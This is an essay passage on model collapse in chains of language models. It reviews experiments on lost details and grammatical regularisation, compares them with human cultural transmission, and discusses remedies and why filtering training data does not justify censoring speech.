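*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes a game of telephone played by a chain of language models. Gemini 3.0 Flash received an invented 195-word news story about library renovations and wrote a message passing on the important parts. A new copy of the model received only that message and did the same, and so on for 100 steps. Over 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 out of 26 details in the story survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt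 soon disappeared. Asking the last model to write for a human reader didn't recover any of the lost details.

Across several such experiments, people who read the passed-on texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. Some of the loss occurred because the model was following an instruction to select what was important for each copy. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used one model throughout, and other models might converge on different details. Loops that include pictures seem to behave similarly. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares this convergence with the way people's retellings drift towards what they expect.

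Guo and colleagues added retraining to the chain. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for ten generations, starting from the original weights each time. In LLaMA-2's output, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Regular forms replaced irregular ones, so "wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" lasted until the tenth. The rate of loss at different frequencies closely followed a curve that other researchers had fitted to human language.

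Constructions that depend on conversation, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and basic sentence patterns after about nine. Guo and colleagues interpret this as conversational skill being lost before grammar. But how long a construction lasted also depended strongly on how common it was, so rarity may explain much of this order.

They also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. Human text scored 0.43, while LLaMA-2's output rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Their explanation is that regular patterns spread at first because they are easier to learn, but decay if nothing requires the text to communicate. When the starting text was already perfectly regular, the score still rose early on, but only from 0.52 to 0.54.

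Keeping a random 70% of the text in each generation made no significant difference. When a larger model instead kept the 70% that communicated best, judged partly by whether questions could be answered from it, the score was still 0.48 in the tenth generation. Guo and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Kirby and colleagues, in which languages degenerated when people only had to pass them on, but became well structured when people also had to use them to communicate. An intervention that helps both people and models is better evidence of a shared process than any resemblance between their outputs. However, the two interventions differed, because the larger model graded texts without taking part in a conversation.

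Guo and colleagues call the link between human and machine chains a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior and learn in the same way. Successive models that restart from the same weights fit this assumption better than people do.

### Where people and models part ways

People also learn from things that nobody wrote down. Someone who believes a bridge is safe may see it collapse, whereas a model in pre-training learns only from what others wrote about bridges. AI agents that run their own tests reduce this difference.

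People also have motives for what they pass on. A programmer may answer questions to build a reputation, and a marketer may repeat a claim for money. Griffiths and Kalish warn that if some learners are more likely than others to have successors, the chain may no longer end at the learners' prior. Such inequality is normal in human societies, where famous people have more listeners.

Polarisation can widen a distribution, while model collapse usually narrows it. Suppose 80 of 100 people hold a moderate view, scored 0, and ten people hold each of the extreme views, scored −1 and 1. If half the moderates move to each extreme, everyone then holds a view that was once in the tails. The variance of opinion rises from 0.2 to 1, while the number of different views falls from three to two. Adding rare views is a sensible remedy for a collapsing model, but it would help here only if they were the moderate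 ones that had disappeared.

People who distrust a source may treat accurate information from it as evidence for the opposite. Ordinary training has no counterpart to this. Developers can tell a chatbot to ignore certain websites, which looks similar, but they can also delete that instruction.

Developers can retrain a damaged model on archived data, but keeping books in libraries can't restore people's trust in their contents. However, a community seldom depends entirely on one feedback loop. Greenlanders, for example, kept speaking their language even though its Wikipedia edition filled with nonsense.

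### Which remedies transfer

Keeping old data works best against sampling loss, and it works only if the data were accurate when collected and still are. Old clicks preserve a recommender's earlier bias, a web archive preserves errors such as the coati's nickname, and facts go out of date.

Fresh data help in more of the cases, but the amount needed depends on how fast the source changes. Le's word-trigram models were tested on how much fresh training text they needed to cover 80% of the rare words that a fully fresh text would contain. They needed about 30% if the source stayed the same and about 45% if the source text was completely replaced in every generation.

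New information also needs enough weight to make a difference. In the two-language example, suppose that B is correct and that three in ten learners hear it from a speaker outside the chain. Learners who sample then end up with A 50% of the time instead of 60%. Even if every learner had an outside teacher, the figure would be 36%, because a single object is weak evidence against the prior. New items likewise don't help if a recommender never shows them, nor do outside voices if the members of an echo chamber never believe them. Above the trust threshold of Qiu and colleagues, new measurements keep arriving but have little effect.

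The effect of a filter depends on where its standard comes from. Le distinguishes filters that keep what is typical, what scores best and what passes a test against the world. Keeping what is typical removes rare items, and ranking songs by popularity has much the same effect. Keeping what scores best can raise average quality but still reduces variety. Le also cites work showing that a checking program can improve a model only up to the checker's own level. Filters based on resemblance generally fail, but Drayson and colleagues found that selecting training text with a detector of AI-written text can prevent collapse, perhaps because the detector penalises phrases that models overuse.

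The filter that Guo and colleagues used has a different limitation. It rewarded text that was consistent and easy to understand, so a clear, coherent falsehood could pass. It also only slowed the loss of irregular verbs, which declined by 15% over ten generations, compared with 43% without a filter.

Labels of origin are most useful for preventing double counting, because they can show that several reports rely on one source. The label "written by AI" often doesn't show where a claim came from, because a human author may have taken it from a chatbot. A better label would trace the claim to its source. Developers can use such labels to give repeated claims less weight automatically, whereas readers have to make that adjustment themselves.

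Checking against real-world evidence addresses all four processes to some extent. It can restore a lost fact, test an unpopular option, expose a shared error and produce fresh data, but only where evidence can settle the question and checking takes few resources. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion as forces that work against lock-in. They leave open whether those forces are strong enough.

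### Why filtering data doesn't justify censoring speech

Developers protect models by removing bad text, which raises the question of whether governments could protect citizens the same way. On the Blog of the APA, Basl and Leshem suggest that if model collapse resembles falling into an echo chamber, this might support the "potential effectiveness" of censorship or labelling. This cautious claim concerns only whether such policies would work. Training experiments can't settle whether a government has the moral or legal right to silence people.

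The two actions also affect different people. Censorship stops an author from publishing a page and other people from reading it. When a developer leaves a page out of a training set, the author can still publish it and others can still read it, just as people can still read a book that a teacher didn't choose for a course.

The comparison is weak even as an argument about effectiveness. A developer can train one model with the disputed text and one without, measure the difference and put the text back. A censor has no second society to compare with, and people can't easily correct a mistaken ban if they can't discuss the evidence against it. Censors also take part in the disputes they judge, so they seldom have an independent standard such as whether a program runs.

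Filters for typical text tend to remove rare words, which is another reason for caution. A rule that suppressed unusual opinions would similarly endanger minority views, including correct ones, and discourage people who find things out for themselves. Suppression could also strengthen an echo chamber if its leaders had predicted this, because members would see the prediction come true.

The best argument for restrictions is that some falsehoods, such as a fake cure for cancer, do harm before anyone can correct them, and that people in an echo chamber wouldn't believe the correction anyway. This may justify a law against selling fake cures, but the justification is the harm to patients, and it would be just as strong if model collapse didn't exist.

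Platforms also have milder options than deletion. For example, moving hostile political posts down the feed made X users slightly warmer towards the other party.
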